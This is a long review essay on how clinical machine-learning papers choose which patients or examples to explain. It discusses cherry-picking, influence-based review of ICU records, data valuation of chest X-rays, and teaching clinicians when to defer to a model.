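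Some researchers choose the patients at random. In *Predicting the risk of heart failure after acute myocardial infarction*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drew one patient at random from those who developed heart failure after a heart attack and one from those who didn't. Petrović, Broggi and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of In-Hospital Mortality after Thrombectomy in Anterior Circulation Large Vessel Occlusion*, did the same with stroke patients, drawing one who died and one who survived after doctors removed a clot from a brain artery. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Time-updated explainable machine learning predicts short-term mortality in peritoneal dialysis patients*, picked a survivor at random but don't say how they chose the patient who died. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting 1-Year Renal Outcomes in Patients with Diabetic Kidney Disease*, show explanations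 for two random patients.

Mauricio, Cárdenas-Grandez and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Survival in Pediatric Congenital Cardiac Surgery Using Machine Learning*, chose babies as examples of a correct prediction of death, a correct prediction of survival and a wrong prediction of death. Kasim, Amir Rudin and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in Asian women*, showed several women who died after a heart attack and several who lived.

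The table compares eight of these papers as examples. They aren't a systematic sample, so they can't show how common each practice is.

| Paper and outcome | Patients in study | Patients explained | Stated selection rule | Predicted risks | Wrong prediction shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fierley and colleagues: repeat surgery | 160 | 2 | None | 98.2%, 0.0% | Outcomes not given |
| Gao and colleagues: weak bladder muscle | 538 | 3 | None | 97%, 10%, 28% | Yes, a missed patient |
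| Fan and colleagues: cost above benchmark | 2,081 | 1 | None | 96% | Outcome not given |
| Lin and colleagues: heart failure | 1,220 | 2 | One at random from each outcome group | 69.3%, 0.3% | No |
| Mauricio and colleagues: death after surgery | 565 | 3 | One for each of three categories | 100%, 4%, 93% | Yes, a false alarm |
| Wang and colleagues: death within six months | 1,484 | 2 | Random for the survivor only | 83%, 12% | No |
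| Kasim and colleagues: death in hospital | 871 | Several | None, but grouped by outcome | Not given in the text | Not clear from the text |
| Li and colleagues: kidney decline within a year | 322 | 2 | Random | Not given | Outcomes not given |

Only two of the eight clearly show a wrong prediction. None of the 13 predicted risks lies between 28% and 69%, so borderline patients are almost absent, though some of these models may predict a mid-range risk for few patients. None of the papers tested what clinicians or anyone else learned from the figures, so arguments for or against each choice rest on the patients shown and on arithmetic.

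### Pairs of extreme patients

Explaining two patients with extreme predictions shows which features can change a prediction substantially, which helps readers judge whether the model relies on sensible ones. The pressure difference across the 14-year-old's narrowing was 81 mmHg, compared with a median of about 33 in the whole study, and it was one of the strongest contributors to his prediction of 98.2%. No single feature dominated the 11-year-old's explanation, but several smaller ones, such as treatment at that visit, together lowered his prediction to zero.

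But two patients can give the wrong idea of how a feature works. In Gao and colleagues' model, the risk curve for bladder wall thickness is U-shaped, so thick walls raise the predicted risk, but walls thinner than about 3 mm also raise it a good deal. The high-risk man's wall was 7.3 mm thick, which raised his predicted risk more than anything else did, and the low-risk man's was 4.4 mm thick, which lowered his. A reader who saw only these two men would naturally conclude that thicker walls mean higher risk. If the high-risk man had had a very thin wall, the reader could have concluded that thinner walls mean higher risk.

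The missed man is probably the most instructive of the three, because he looks so much like the man the model got right.

| | Correctly low-risk | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Bladder wall | 4.4 mm | 4.0 mm |
| Maximum urine flow | 12.7 mL/s | 13.4 mL/s |
| Urine left in the bladder | 137 mL | 140 mL |
| Weak bladder muscle | No | Yes |

In both men, the wall thickness and flow lowered the predicted risk, while the leftover urine raised it. If the figure had left out the man the model missed, a clinician could take the low-risk explanation as good evidence that the bladder is healthy. Gao and colleagues suggest that borderline patients with conflicting measurements like his may need invasive testing. They don't show a false alarm, although their results imply that there were about nine in the test set.

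Two extreme cases also can't show how common each kind of patient is. Fierley and colleagues validated their surgery model on 59 visits, four of which led to surgery. Their average results imply about three correct flags, three false alarms, one missed patient and 52 visits correctly left unflagged. The two boys take up equal space on the page, but there were almost nine times as many unflagged visits as flagged ones. About half the flags were wrong, and readers can't tell whether the 14-year-old's was one of them, though his high score probably made his flag more likely to be correct than most.

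### One random patient from each outcome group

A random draw stops researchers from picking the neatest explanation. The heart failure patient Lin and colleagues drew had a normal ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) of 56%. Ejection fraction was the model's most important feature, and about three-quarters of the patients who developed heart failure had one below 50%. Someone looking for a clear illustration would probably have chosen one of those patients.

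The other patient stayed free of heart failure and had a predicted risk of only 0.3%, despite having more than three times as much of an enzyme that signals heart damage. So the model can predict a risk this low despite a bad test result, but one pair of patients can't show whether this happens often.

One pair is also unlikely to include an error. The model correctly identified 79.5% of the patients who developed heart failure and 93.9% of those who did not. If those rates apply to the patients drawn, both predictions will be correct about 75% of the time. The paper's results table also gives a lower figure, 67.6%, for the patients who developed heart failure, which would reduce that chance to 63%. To be 95% sure of showing at least one error, the researchers would need 11 pairs, or seven with the lower figure.

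Choosing one patient from each outcome group also affects which errors appear. With the higher figure, the test set of 366 patients would contain about 18 false alarms and 15 missed patients. But a random pair chosen this way would include a missed patient about 20% of the time and a false alarm only 6% of the time, because far fewer patients developed heart failure than didn't.

False alarms are the main weakness of Kasim and colleagues' best model. In their validation data, 81 women had a predicted risk of 50% or more, and 60 of them lived. The model would still correctly leave a randomly chosen survivor unflagged three times out of four, so a figure showing one woman who died and one who survived would usually not include a false alarm. The high predictions may be partly due to the training data, in which the researchers made deaths artificially common. This tends to push predicted risks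 up. Most of the other papers did something similar, so a printed 98% or 83% may not be close to the patient's true risk.

Researchers can also read too much into two patients. Li and colleagues note that different features dominated their two explanations and take this as a sign that the model weighs the information differently for each patient. But even a model with one fixed weight per feature would usually give two patients different dominant features, because their data differ.

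Other explanations raise questions that could be answered only by explaining predictions for more patients. For the patient who died in Wang and colleagues' study, a low red cell count and a high haemoglobin level both raised the predicted risk, which is odd because red cells carry haemoglobin. Kasim and colleagues list high blood pressure as a predictor of death in two women, although the women who died had lower blood pressure on average than those who lived. Either result could be a quirk of one patient or a fault in the model.

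### Showing a wrong prediction on purpose

The false alarm in Mauricio and colleagues' paper was a 23-day-old boy weighing 2.57 kg, who survived although the model gave him a 93% risk of death. Low weight made the largest contribution in his LIME explanation, at 21%. It contributed the same percentage for the 1.4 kg baby whose death the model predicted correctly. The software had put every baby of 2.58 kg or less into one band, so it treated the two weights as equivalent. A reader can notice this only because the paper shows both patients.

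The researchers also look for a sign that a prediction is wrong. They subtract the total contributions against the prediction from the total for it, then divide by the total against. This gave 5.5 and 1.5 for the two correct predictions and 0.9 for the wrong one, so they suggest that a value below 1 might indicate a mistake. They rightly ask for more tests. The cutoff is based on a single error, and another correct prediction in the paper comes close to it. That prediction was for a fourth baby, who died as predicted and whose totals of about 60% for and 28% against give a value of about 1.15.

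They show no missed death because the model caught all 44 deaths in the test set. But only 77 babies in the original data had died, and the researchers duplicated those records to make 462 before splitting the data into training and test sets. Almost all the deaths in the test set were therefore probably copies of records the model was trained on, so it could well miss deaths among new patients.

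### Cherry-picking and why it is hard to detect

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) study the related choice of which counterfactual explanation to give someone. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the person's data that would reverse the model's prediction, and there are usually many such changes. In their example, a lender tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned 10,000 more and worked for two more years. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features, so he should have given her the second one, which changes only one.

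For the formal definition, take all the explanations that the provider's models and methods could produce for one person. The provider has a score for ranking them, such as the number of features changed, and a fixed way to break ties. An explanation e is cherry-picked if

rank(e) > 1

In other words, the provider's own rule would have picked a different explanation.

The provider can get around this by choosing the explanation first and then finding a score that justifies it. In another example, the explanation with the fewest changes alters income and gender. If the provider switches to a standard measure of distance, an explanation that does not change gender ranks first by a small margin. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment "omittance".

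They tested by computer whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking, using the Adult dataset and an imaginary provider who avoids explanations that change sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code and the random seeds, the numbers that fix the software's random choices. When the provider claimed to rank explanations by distance, the auditor could detect the cherry-picking. When the provider claimed to rank them by the number of changes, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first 10 people but 8 in the first 100. A random sample of 10 from those 100 people would have included none of the eight about 42% of the time.

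Detecting the selection is even harder when the auditor doesn't know the seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran the software with and without the restriction for 100 matched choices of seed, averaging the results over 500 people each time. Random variation was enough to hide the selection, since the restricted explanations, which might be expected to need more changes, needed fewer in 25 of the 100 pairs.

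An auditor who sees only the explanations, and knows nothing about the model or method, generally can't rule out cherry-picking. One exception is a set of explanations too complex for the type of model the provider claims to use. Even reproducing an explanation exactly shows only that the stated procedure could have produced it, because the provider may have tried many others and dropped them.

### How far the argument applies to patients

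The definition also applies to choosing patients from the test set. A patient is cherry-picked if the stated selection rule would have chosen someone else. Hinns and colleagues include the selection of data among the choices a provider can exploit. Several papers in the table state no rule, so nobody can check whether one was followed. This doesn't show an intent to mislead, since researchers naturally print clear examples. But calling a patient "representative" after choosing them is a bit like choosing the score afterwards, because almost any patient is representative in some sense.

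The experimental results don't carry over directly because they depend on random variation in the software that generates counterfactuals, whereas the list of patients is fixed and often short. Anyone with the predictions for Fierley and colleagues' 59 visits could quickly check whether 98.2% and 0.0% were the highest and lowest. Access to the data is more likely to be the obstacle. Fan and colleagues, for example, share their records only on request and with an ethics committee's permission.

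Researchers can repeat a random draw until they get a patient they like, just as they can change a random seed until they get a result they like. If one patient in ten has a neat explanation, a researcher who makes ten draws has a 65% chance of finding at least one such patient, and readers would have no way of knowing about the other nine draws.

### A selection rule fixed in advance

Hinns and colleagues conclude that limiting the provider's choices beforehand is better than looking for cherry-picking afterwards. They recommend fully disclosing settings and seeds, declaring seeds in advance, and adopting common standards within each field. When choosing patients, the equivalent is to write down the selection rule before anyone looks at the explanations, and to print it with the figure. Fierley and colleagues had a pre-registered study protocol, which would be a natural place for such a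 rule.

The rule should specify the dataset, the groups, the number of patients from each group and the seed for any random draw. For Kasim and colleagues' model, the rule might select one random woman from each of the four groups below, plus the woman whose predicted risk is closest to the 50% threshold.

| Group in the validation data | Women |
|---|---|
| Correct flags | 21 |
| False alarms | 60 |
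| Missed patients | 1 |
| Correct non-flags | 180 |

Five explanations would fit in one figure, with the counts beside them. A paper with more space could also include a plot of how the predictions for 20 random patients build up feature by feature, as Gao and colleagues do.

A rule for choosing patients can be fixed in advance and still be a poor one. A plan to show the patients with the highest and lowest predictions would be honest, but it would leave out the borderline patients.

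Researchers can avoid choosing which patients to explain by explaining everyone in a small, well-defined group. Fan and colleagues tested their model on 12 new patients and described all four whom it scored as high-risk. All four stayed within the cost benchmark, but staff had acted on the warnings, so it is unclear whether the predictions were wrong or the staff prevented the extra costs.

Reporting guidelines could make such rules routine. Fierley and colleagues state that they followed TRIPOD, a checklist for papers on prediction models, and STROBE, one for observational studies, but their paper gives no rule for choosing the two boys. With one extra checklist item, researchers would also have to report how they chose the individual patients they explain and whether they decided this before seeing the explanations.

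## An intensive care study: showing a doctor the records that most change a result

Another way to select cases is to start from a conclusion and find the records it depends on most. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues did this in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) and showed the records to an intensive care doctor. The patients in such records may be typical or unusual, and at high or low risk. If one of the records is wrong, the conclusion may be too.

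This study's conclusion is about a treatment policy (a rule for choosing a patient's treatment), not a risk score. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well patients would do under a new policy, using the records of patients whose doctors were not following it. It relies on the times those doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends, so a few records can have a large effect on the estimate.

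These estimates can be badly wrong. In *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, Matsson and Johansson (2021) evaluated a policy of giving sepsis patients no fluids or vasopressors, and it appeared to do better than the doctors' actual treatment. This is probably because doctors nearly always treat the sickest patients, so the estimate largely excluded them.

### Influence in a group of ten patients

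The influence of a record is the change in the estimate when the software leaves that record out, as a share of the original estimate:

influence of record j = |estimate without j − estimate with all records| / |estimate with all records|

Suppose ten patients received the treatment that a new policy recommends, and each has a score for how well they did. Nine scored 0.2 and one scored 1.0, so the average is 0.28.

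| Patient left out | New average | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| The one with 1.0 | 0.200 | 29% |
| Any one with 0.2 | 0.289 | 3% |

At the 5% threshold that Gottesman and colleagues use, the doctor would see only the patient with 1.0. That is a sensible use of the doctor's time because, if the 1.0 was a typing error for 0.1, the correct average is 0.19, and checking any of the other nine patients would not have revealed the error.

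### Influence over a hospital stay

Each record in the study is one step in a patient's stay, consisting of the patient's condition, the treatment and the condition that followed. To estimate the value of a treatment for a patient in a given condition, the software averages over similar steps in which doctors gave that treatment. Each step contributes its immediate result plus the estimated value of what would come next under the new policy. Leaving out a step therefore changes the averages that include it and the estimates for earlier steps that lead to it. Recalculating everything thousands of times would take too long, so Gottesman and colleagues derived formulas that give each step's exact influence directly.

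A step tends to have high influence if few other steps are similar and it leads to unusually good or bad results. In a simulation of movement across a map, the researchers removed most of the data from two regions. The remaining steps had high influence in the region that led to rewards and almost none in the region that didn't. MMD-critic, which ignores outcomes, could pick a criticism from either region.

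Influence also depends on the evaluation method. When the researchers applied three related methods to the same simulated cancer patients, the five most influential patients were different for each method. A doctor's review of the patients identified by one method therefore does not check an estimate made with another.

### What to do with an influential record

If no record exceeds the threshold, Gottesman and colleagues treat the estimate as apparently reliable, but they warn that it could still be wrong for other reasons.

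If some records exceed the influence threshold, a doctor judges whether each patient's change in condition was a likely result of the treatment. If all the changes look plausible, the analysts can have some confidence in the estimate. If one doesn't, they can reject the estimate, recalculate it without that record, or limit the conclusion to patients whose estimates don't depend on that record. Sometimes every step in a sequence leading to one unusual result has the same influence, so the doctor needs to see only one of them.

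Sometimes an influential step leads to a condition in which no similar patient received the recommended treatment. The analysts then can't evaluate the policy from the data and don't need to ask a doctor, but they do learn what kind of data they lack.

The researchers illustrated these rules with simulated cancer patients, for whom they could calculate the true value of a policy. The policy was to give chemotherapy for 15 months and then none until month 30.

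| Simulated data | Influential records | Error in the estimate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many patients, predictable responses | None | Under 1% | Reliable |
| Fewer patients, predictable responses | A sequence ending in a dead end | 38% | Impossible to evaluate |
| Somewhat variable responses | Several, all typical responses | 8% | A doctor would accept it |
| More variable responses | Extreme outliers | 23% | A doctor would reject it |

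The last two rows best support involving a doctor, because both datasets had records above the threshold and only someone who knew how patients normally respond could tell the better estimate from the worse one. But no doctor reviewed the simulated patients, and four examples are too few to show how often the rules lead to the right conclusion.

### Two suspicious records in intensive care

Gottesman and colleagues tested their method on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. They studied patients with acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure), which doctors treat with fluids, vasopressors or both. The policy recommends the dose combination, out of 16, that doctors had used most often in the 50 most similar situations. The researchers derived it from 346 patients' stays and evaluated it on another 346, which contained 6,863 steps. The score for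 each step depended mainly on the next blood pressure reading and ranged from −1 for the lowest readings to 0 for acceptable ones.

Six steps, fewer than one in a thousand, had an influence above 5%. For each, the researchers plotted the patient's treatments, blood pressure, urine output and level of consciousness before and after the step. They report an intensive care doctor's verdict on two of the six.

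The first had an influence of 29%. The patient's blood pressure seemed to fall sharply, but nobody gave any treatment. The patient was otherwise stable, alert and producing a normal amount of urine, so the intensivist concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief, clinically unimportant fall. When the researchers replaced the reading with the patient's most recent normal value, 80 mmHg, and reran the analysis, the step no longer exceeded the threshold.

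In the other case, the patient suddenly became less conscious and their blood pressure worsened, but treatment didn't begin until the next step. The intensivist attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, this record also fell below the threshold.

The drop in influence doesn't prove that the intensivist was right. Replacing an extreme value with an ordinary one will usually reduce a record's influence, whether or not the original was correct. If the first patient's blood pressure really fell briefly, the correction removed a real event from the data.

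Both problems could also be common in less influential records. The researchers' software kept the lowest blood pressure since the previous treatment decision, so it would always keep a single faulty low reading. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a hospital record may show when a treatment was ordered rather than when it was given, which could put many treatments at the wrong time. Correcting one record may therefore not be enough, and an influential error is a good reason to look for others like it.

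### One doctor and no other selection

This evidence comes from only one clinician, who had also helped prepare the data. The researchers show the other four influential steps, two of which came from the same patient, without a medical judgment on them. They also don't report how much the estimate changed after the corrections, so readers can't tell whether the errors affected the conclusion about the policy.

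The study did not compare influential records with random or high-risk ones. Six steps drawn at random would have had only about a 0.2% chance of including either of the two suspicious records, though they might have revealed other errors if errors are common. A list of the sickest-looking patients might well have included both, because one patient had an alarmingly low blood pressure and the other was getting worse. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* recommends reviewing both extreme cases and those with the greatest effect on the result. In that paper, a few patients who died in the emergency department had a large effect on estimated mortality.

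The intensivist's discoveries were also mostly about the data. Finding a faulty reading and a wrong time stamp is useful, but neither error explains why the policy recommends one treatment over another.

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) learned more about a model by choosing patients for whom its output was surprising. They rebuilt the AI Clinician, a published policy for treating sepsis, and selected patients for whom it recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors gave or predicted a much better outcome than actually occurred. They then checked the predictions for two patients against the medical notes. One patient was recovering well from heart surgery, but the policy recommended large amounts of fluid and a vasopressor.

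Doctors had chosen that treatment in only 6 of 632 similar situations, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 patients who received the usual treatment, 13 died. The model had therefore ranked a treatment that hardly anyone received above the usual one. Checking how much each patient affected the treatment's survival rate would not have revealed this, because the rate stays at 100% when any one of the six survivors is left out.

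The same patient led the researchers to another fault. The model predicted that she would leave intensive care while still on vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. They then checked all the simulated stays in which the patient survived to discharge, and in 52.8% the patient was still on vasopressors at the end, compared with 4.9% of the real ones. Ji and colleagues raised these questions by examining only two patients, but they did not test whether a different selection of patients would have raised them too.

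### Errors shared by many records

Leaving out one record at a time can miss an error that affects many records. Suppose there are 100 patients, of whom 90 have a value of 0.2 and ten have 1.0. The average is again 0.28, but leaving out any one patient with 1.0 lowers it by only 2.6%. With a 5% threshold, the doctor would see none of these records, even though leaving out all ten would lower the average by 29%.

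*Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports an error in software that several research groups used to prepare MIMIC-III data for risk models. The software sorted patients' visits by row number instead of discharge date, so it attached some deaths to the wrong visit. Correcting the labels raised the proportion of visits labelled as followed by death from 5.42% to 10.83%. Removing single visits would have been a poor way to find this error because it affected labels throughout the dataset.

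One response is to look for the group of records with the greatest combined influence. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) give an exact formula for a group's influence in linear regression. They object that analysts usually set influence thresholds by rules of thumb, and derive a test of whether the largest influence in a dataset is greater than expected by chance. The test doesn't cover the method Gottesman and colleagues used, so their 5% threshold remains a matter of judgement.

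A method that works by removing records cannot directly reveal gaps in the data. Matsson and Johansson point out that if doctors never give a treatment in some situation, there is no case of it to inspect. They chose ten patient histories as prototypes and compared the AI Clinician's recommendations with what doctors did for patients like each one. For two of the four prototypes they describe in detail, the AI Clinician recommended a combination of drugs that doctors never gave such patients. Gottesman and colleagues' dead-end rule can detect some of these gaps, but only those next to an influential record.

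### Applying influence to a risk model

A clinical prediction model has no treatment policy to evaluate, but evaluators' conclusions about it can also depend on a few patients. For example, the results of Fierley and colleagues' surgery model imply that only seven of the 59 visits were flagged or missed. Which visits are influential depends on the result the evaluator wants to check.

| Result | Value | Visits with influence above 5% |
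|---|---|---|
| Share of surgeries the model caught | 3 of 4 | The missed patient (33%) and the three correct flags (11% each) |
| Share of flags that were correct | 3 of 6 | The three correct flags and the three false alarms (20% each) |

An evaluator who checked both results would review seven visits and none of the 52 that the model correctly left unflagged. Such a review is a practical way to check whether a model's reported performance depends on a wrong outcome or a faulty measurement. But it could easily overlook the asthma effect, as could a review of missed patients.

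Evaluators can also ask which training records are responsible for a prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, did this with a model that predicts whether patients with diabetes will return to hospital within 30 days. They trained it on about 20,000 patients after removing 20 of the 24 children under ten, which left three who had been readmitted and one who hadn't. The model then made many wrong predictions for children. The cause was not obvious from its coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the feature for being a child. Koh and Liang then took one child with a wrong prediction and calculated the influence of every training record on it. The four remaining children each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

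The demonstration is clear, though the researchers knew what they were looking for and no clinician took part. They used a fast approximation to avoid retraining the model for every patient. The method is less dependable for neural networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that the effect of leaving out a record can vary a good deal with the randomness of retraining, and that leaving out one record at a time can miss the effects of groups of records.

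*Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) describes a model used in hospitals that explains every prediction with influence calculations. The model converts these calculations into scores for the patient's features, but doesn't use them to pick which patients clinicians should review.

### A later test with radiologists

The closest later test with clinicians used a related measure to find wrong labels. Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, studied a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Software had extracted the labels for its 2,000 training images from written reports. The researchers valued each image by how much it improved the model's accuracy, averaged over many sets of other images, much as SHAP averages over orders of features. Three radiologists then relabelled 300 of the images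 by majority vote.

| Images | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 100 with the lowest values | 65 |
| 100 with the highest values | 22 |
| 100 chosen at random | 20 |

Radiologists who reviewed the lowest-value images therefore found about three times as many errors as they did in a random sample. This is much stronger evidence than the hypotension study provides, because it includes a comparison and three clinicians. But it doesn't directly support Gottesman and colleagues' measure. When Tang and colleagues ranked images by the effect of leaving out each one individually, removing the highest- or lowest-ranked images made little difference to the model's accuracy.

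The highest-value images were a poor place to look for wrong labels, and they were not typical of the training set. All 100 were labeled as pneumonia, compared with only 10% of the training images. The 22 with wrong labels all showed some other abnormality, such as a mass, which may be why they still helped the model. The radiologists were asked to correct labels, and the study did not test whether seeing these images helped them predict the model's outputs or errors.

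## Pneumothorax X-rays and deferral: choosing examples that teach users what a model will do

A teaching set is a small set of examples chosen so that someone who studies them can predict what the model will do with new cases. This purpose differs from that of the X-ray relabelling for Tang and colleagues, in which radiologists corrected a model's data. The software builds a teaching set by trying out examples on a simulated learner, so how well the set teaches real users depends on how closely they resemble that learner.

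### Choosing examples for a simulated learner

Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, used a method called Bayesian Teaching with a model that looks for pneumothorax in chest X-rays. In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung can collapse. The method starts with the model's decision about one X-ray and looks for other X-rays from which a learner would infer that decision:

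P(choosing D) = P(learner infers Θ after seeing D) × P(D) / (the sum of the same product over all candidate sets)

D is a set of examples, Θ is the model's decision, and P(D) is any preference the researchers have in advance for certain kinds of set, such as small ones. The more likely a set is to lead the learner to the model's decision, the more likely the software is to choose it.

Suppose there are three candidate sets and no preference among them. The second column of the table shows how likely a hypothetical learner thinks the model is to find a pneumothorax in a new X-ray, after seeing each set. The other columns show the chance of choosing each set, given what the model decided.

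| Set | Learner's probability | Chance of choosing it if the model found a pneumothorax | Chance if the model found none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 17% | 58% |

The formula doesn't use the true diagnosis. If the model wrongly finds a pneumothorax, set 1 is still the best choice, because the aim is for the learner to expect the mistake.

The study used AlbuNet, a model that estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a pneumothorax. Its last step turns these probabilities into a decision about the whole image. Folke and colleagues rewrote that step to use four adjustable parameters. The new version was about 90% accurate.

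For each new X-ray, the software drew 10,000 random sets of four training images. Every set had one correct positive, one correct negative, one false alarm and one missed pneumothorax. The simulated learner was a copy of the model, and the software refitted its four numbers to only the images in the set. A set passed if the learner reached the model's decision on the new X-ray with near certainty (to within one in a million). The software then picked one of the passing sets at random.

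The selection may have been less strict than it sounds. Folke and colleagues don't report how many of the 10,000 sets passed, and if most did, the chosen set was little different from a random one with the same four kinds of image. The learner is also an odd stand-in for a radiologist, because it already has AlbuNet's probability for every pixel and only has to learn the cutoff.

Each new X-ray gets its own four examples, so this version of Bayesian Teaching chooses which past patients to show as an explanation, not which patients to explain.

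### The test with radiology residents

Seven radiology residents and one medical student took part. In the first part of the study, each participant rated how likely a pneumothorax was in each of eight X-rays. After each rating, they saw the four examples with their true diagnoses, the model's decisions and heat maps of the pixel probabilities. They then saw the heat map for the new X-ray and predicted the model's decision for it.

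Participants correctly predicted the model's decisions on six of the eight X-rays on average, compared with the four expected from guessing, and nobody got fewer than five right. Their predictions tracked the model's decisions even after the researchers allowed for the participants' own diagnoses, so they weren't simply assuming that the model agreed with them.

The model was wrong on half of the eight test X-rays, although it was about 90% accurate overall. Including extra errors is reasonable in an experiment, since eight X-rays drawn at random would include none 43% of the time. But it makes a score of six out of eight a poor guide to how well the residents would predict the model in practice. Someone who diagnosed every X-ray perfectly and assumed the model was always right would score only four out of eight on this test, but about 90% in ordinary use. The model was also wrong on half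 of the examples, which could teach people to expect far more mistakes than it makes.

In the other two parts, participants saw the model's decision and said whether they would certify the model for similar X-rays. Each part had eight X-rays, and again the model got half of them wrong.

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 46 | 18 |
| Model wrong | 25 | 39 |

Participants certified 72% of the model's correct decisions and 39% of its wrong ones, which Folke and colleagues take as a sign of appropriate trust. If the same rates held for 100 ordinary X-rays, participants would refuse to certify about 31 of the model's decisions, of which about 25 would be correct.

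Certification also depended mostly on whether participants agreed with the diagnosis. They gave agreement as a reason for certifying 16 of the 25 wrong decisions, so they had probably made the same mistakes as the model. Radiologists with no explanations might have done much the same.

### Whether the choice of X-rays helped

The study can't show that choosing the examples well made a difference. Everyone in the prediction part saw selected examples, so there was no comparison group that saw random examples or none. The heat maps alone could explain the result, because they show the pixel probabilities the model bases its decision on. A resident who saw a large bright patch in the heat map for a new X-ray could reasonably predict "pneumothorax" without having seen any examples.

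In the certification parts, Folke and colleagues did compare explanations with and without examples. They matched the 16 X-rays into eight similar pairs, and each participant saw one X-ray from each pair with examples and a heat map, and the other with only a heat map. The examples made no reliable difference, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed an improvement of 20 percentage points.

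In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), Yang, Vong and colleagues had already varied the examples in a larger experiment. They asked 631 lay participants to predict which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", a model had given a photograph. Some participants saw examples that Bayesian Teaching rated as helpful. Others saw examples the researchers call random, but these were spread evenly from helpful to misleading, whereas an ordinary random draw might contain fewer misleading ones. The helpful examples made people better at predicting the model's label when it was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong.

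Heat maps instead helped people predict the model's mistakes but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. Yang and colleagues think this is because people start by assuming the model will agree with them, and the maps make them consider that it might not.

| | Model's correct answers predicted | Model's mistakes predicted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 33% | 50% |
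| Helpful examples and heat maps | 79% | 44% | 55% |

The overall score improved because the model got two-thirds of the photographs wrong. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, the explanations would lower their score from about 80% to about 75%. The explanations could still be worthwhile in a hospital, where missing a model's mistake may do much more harm than doubting a correct answer. But a test made up largely of errors will tend to favour any explanation that makes people more suspicious of the model.

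### Learning when to let the model decide

To use a model well, a clinician needs to know more than when it will be wrong, because the clinician might be even more likely to get the same patients wrong. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, therefore choose examples that teach people when to defer to a model, meaning let it decide.

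Their simulated learner has a habit, such as deferring whenever a case looks difficult, and departs from it only for cases that resemble an example it has studied. Each example's lesson is to defer if the model is likely to do at least as well as the user on that case, and not to defer otherwise. Each example also has a radius, which sets how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. If several lessons apply, the learner follows a weighted vote in which more similar examples count more.

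The software adds one example at a time, choosing the example and radius that would prevent the most errors by the user and model together. In the invented table below, a clinician and a model assess the same 100 patients, and one example per group is enough to teach the right lesson.

| Patients | Number | Clinician's errors | Model's errors | Errors prevented if the clinician always defers | Errors prevented if the clinician never defers |
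|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chest pain | 60 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Chronic lung disease | 25 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Recent chest surgery | 15 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Only an example of a patient with chronic lung disease would help a clinician who always defers. One who never defers needs two examples, first a patient who has had surgery and then one with ordinary chest pain. The right examples would reduce errors from 20 to 10 for the clinician who always defers and from 17 to 10 for the one who never does. If the software mixed up the two clinicians, neither would improve.

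Representative and high-risk selection, by contrast, give every viewer the same examples. A method that looks for prototypes would probably start with a patient with ordinary chest pain. A list of the patients with the highest predicted risks might contain nothing that either clinician needed to learn.

If every case within an example's radius has the same lesson, adding examples has diminishing returns, and the greedy method has the same 63% guarantee as SP-LIME, applied here to the number of errors prevented. If the best possible set would prevent 10 of a user's errors, the greedy set would prevent at least 6.3. Mozannar and colleagues also tried a version that allows mixed lessons within a radius, which has no guarantee but needed fewer examples.

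### Comparisons with other ways of choosing

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They compared it with random selection, a LIME-based selection method, K-medoids, which picks central cases, and a method that picks examples to reveal the model's errors without accounting for the user's errors. The version with the guarantee outperformed all four for users who were more accurate than the model but deferred to it too often.

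A second simulation, with small photographs of animals and vehicles, suggests that the teaching method's advantage depends on how many examples the user sees. The simulated user and model together got 91.0% right before teaching. With four examples, the teaching method raised this to 96.3%, compared with 94.6% for central cases. With 14 examples, both methods reached 96.5%. Representative cases may do as well if the viewer has time for enough of them. However, the simulated users learned every lesson perfectly, unlike real people.

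For the test with people, Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 crowdworkers and divided them into three equal groups. The task was again to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and workers could either answer themselves or press a button to let the model answer. The simulated model was always right about some of 11 topics and always wrong about the others.

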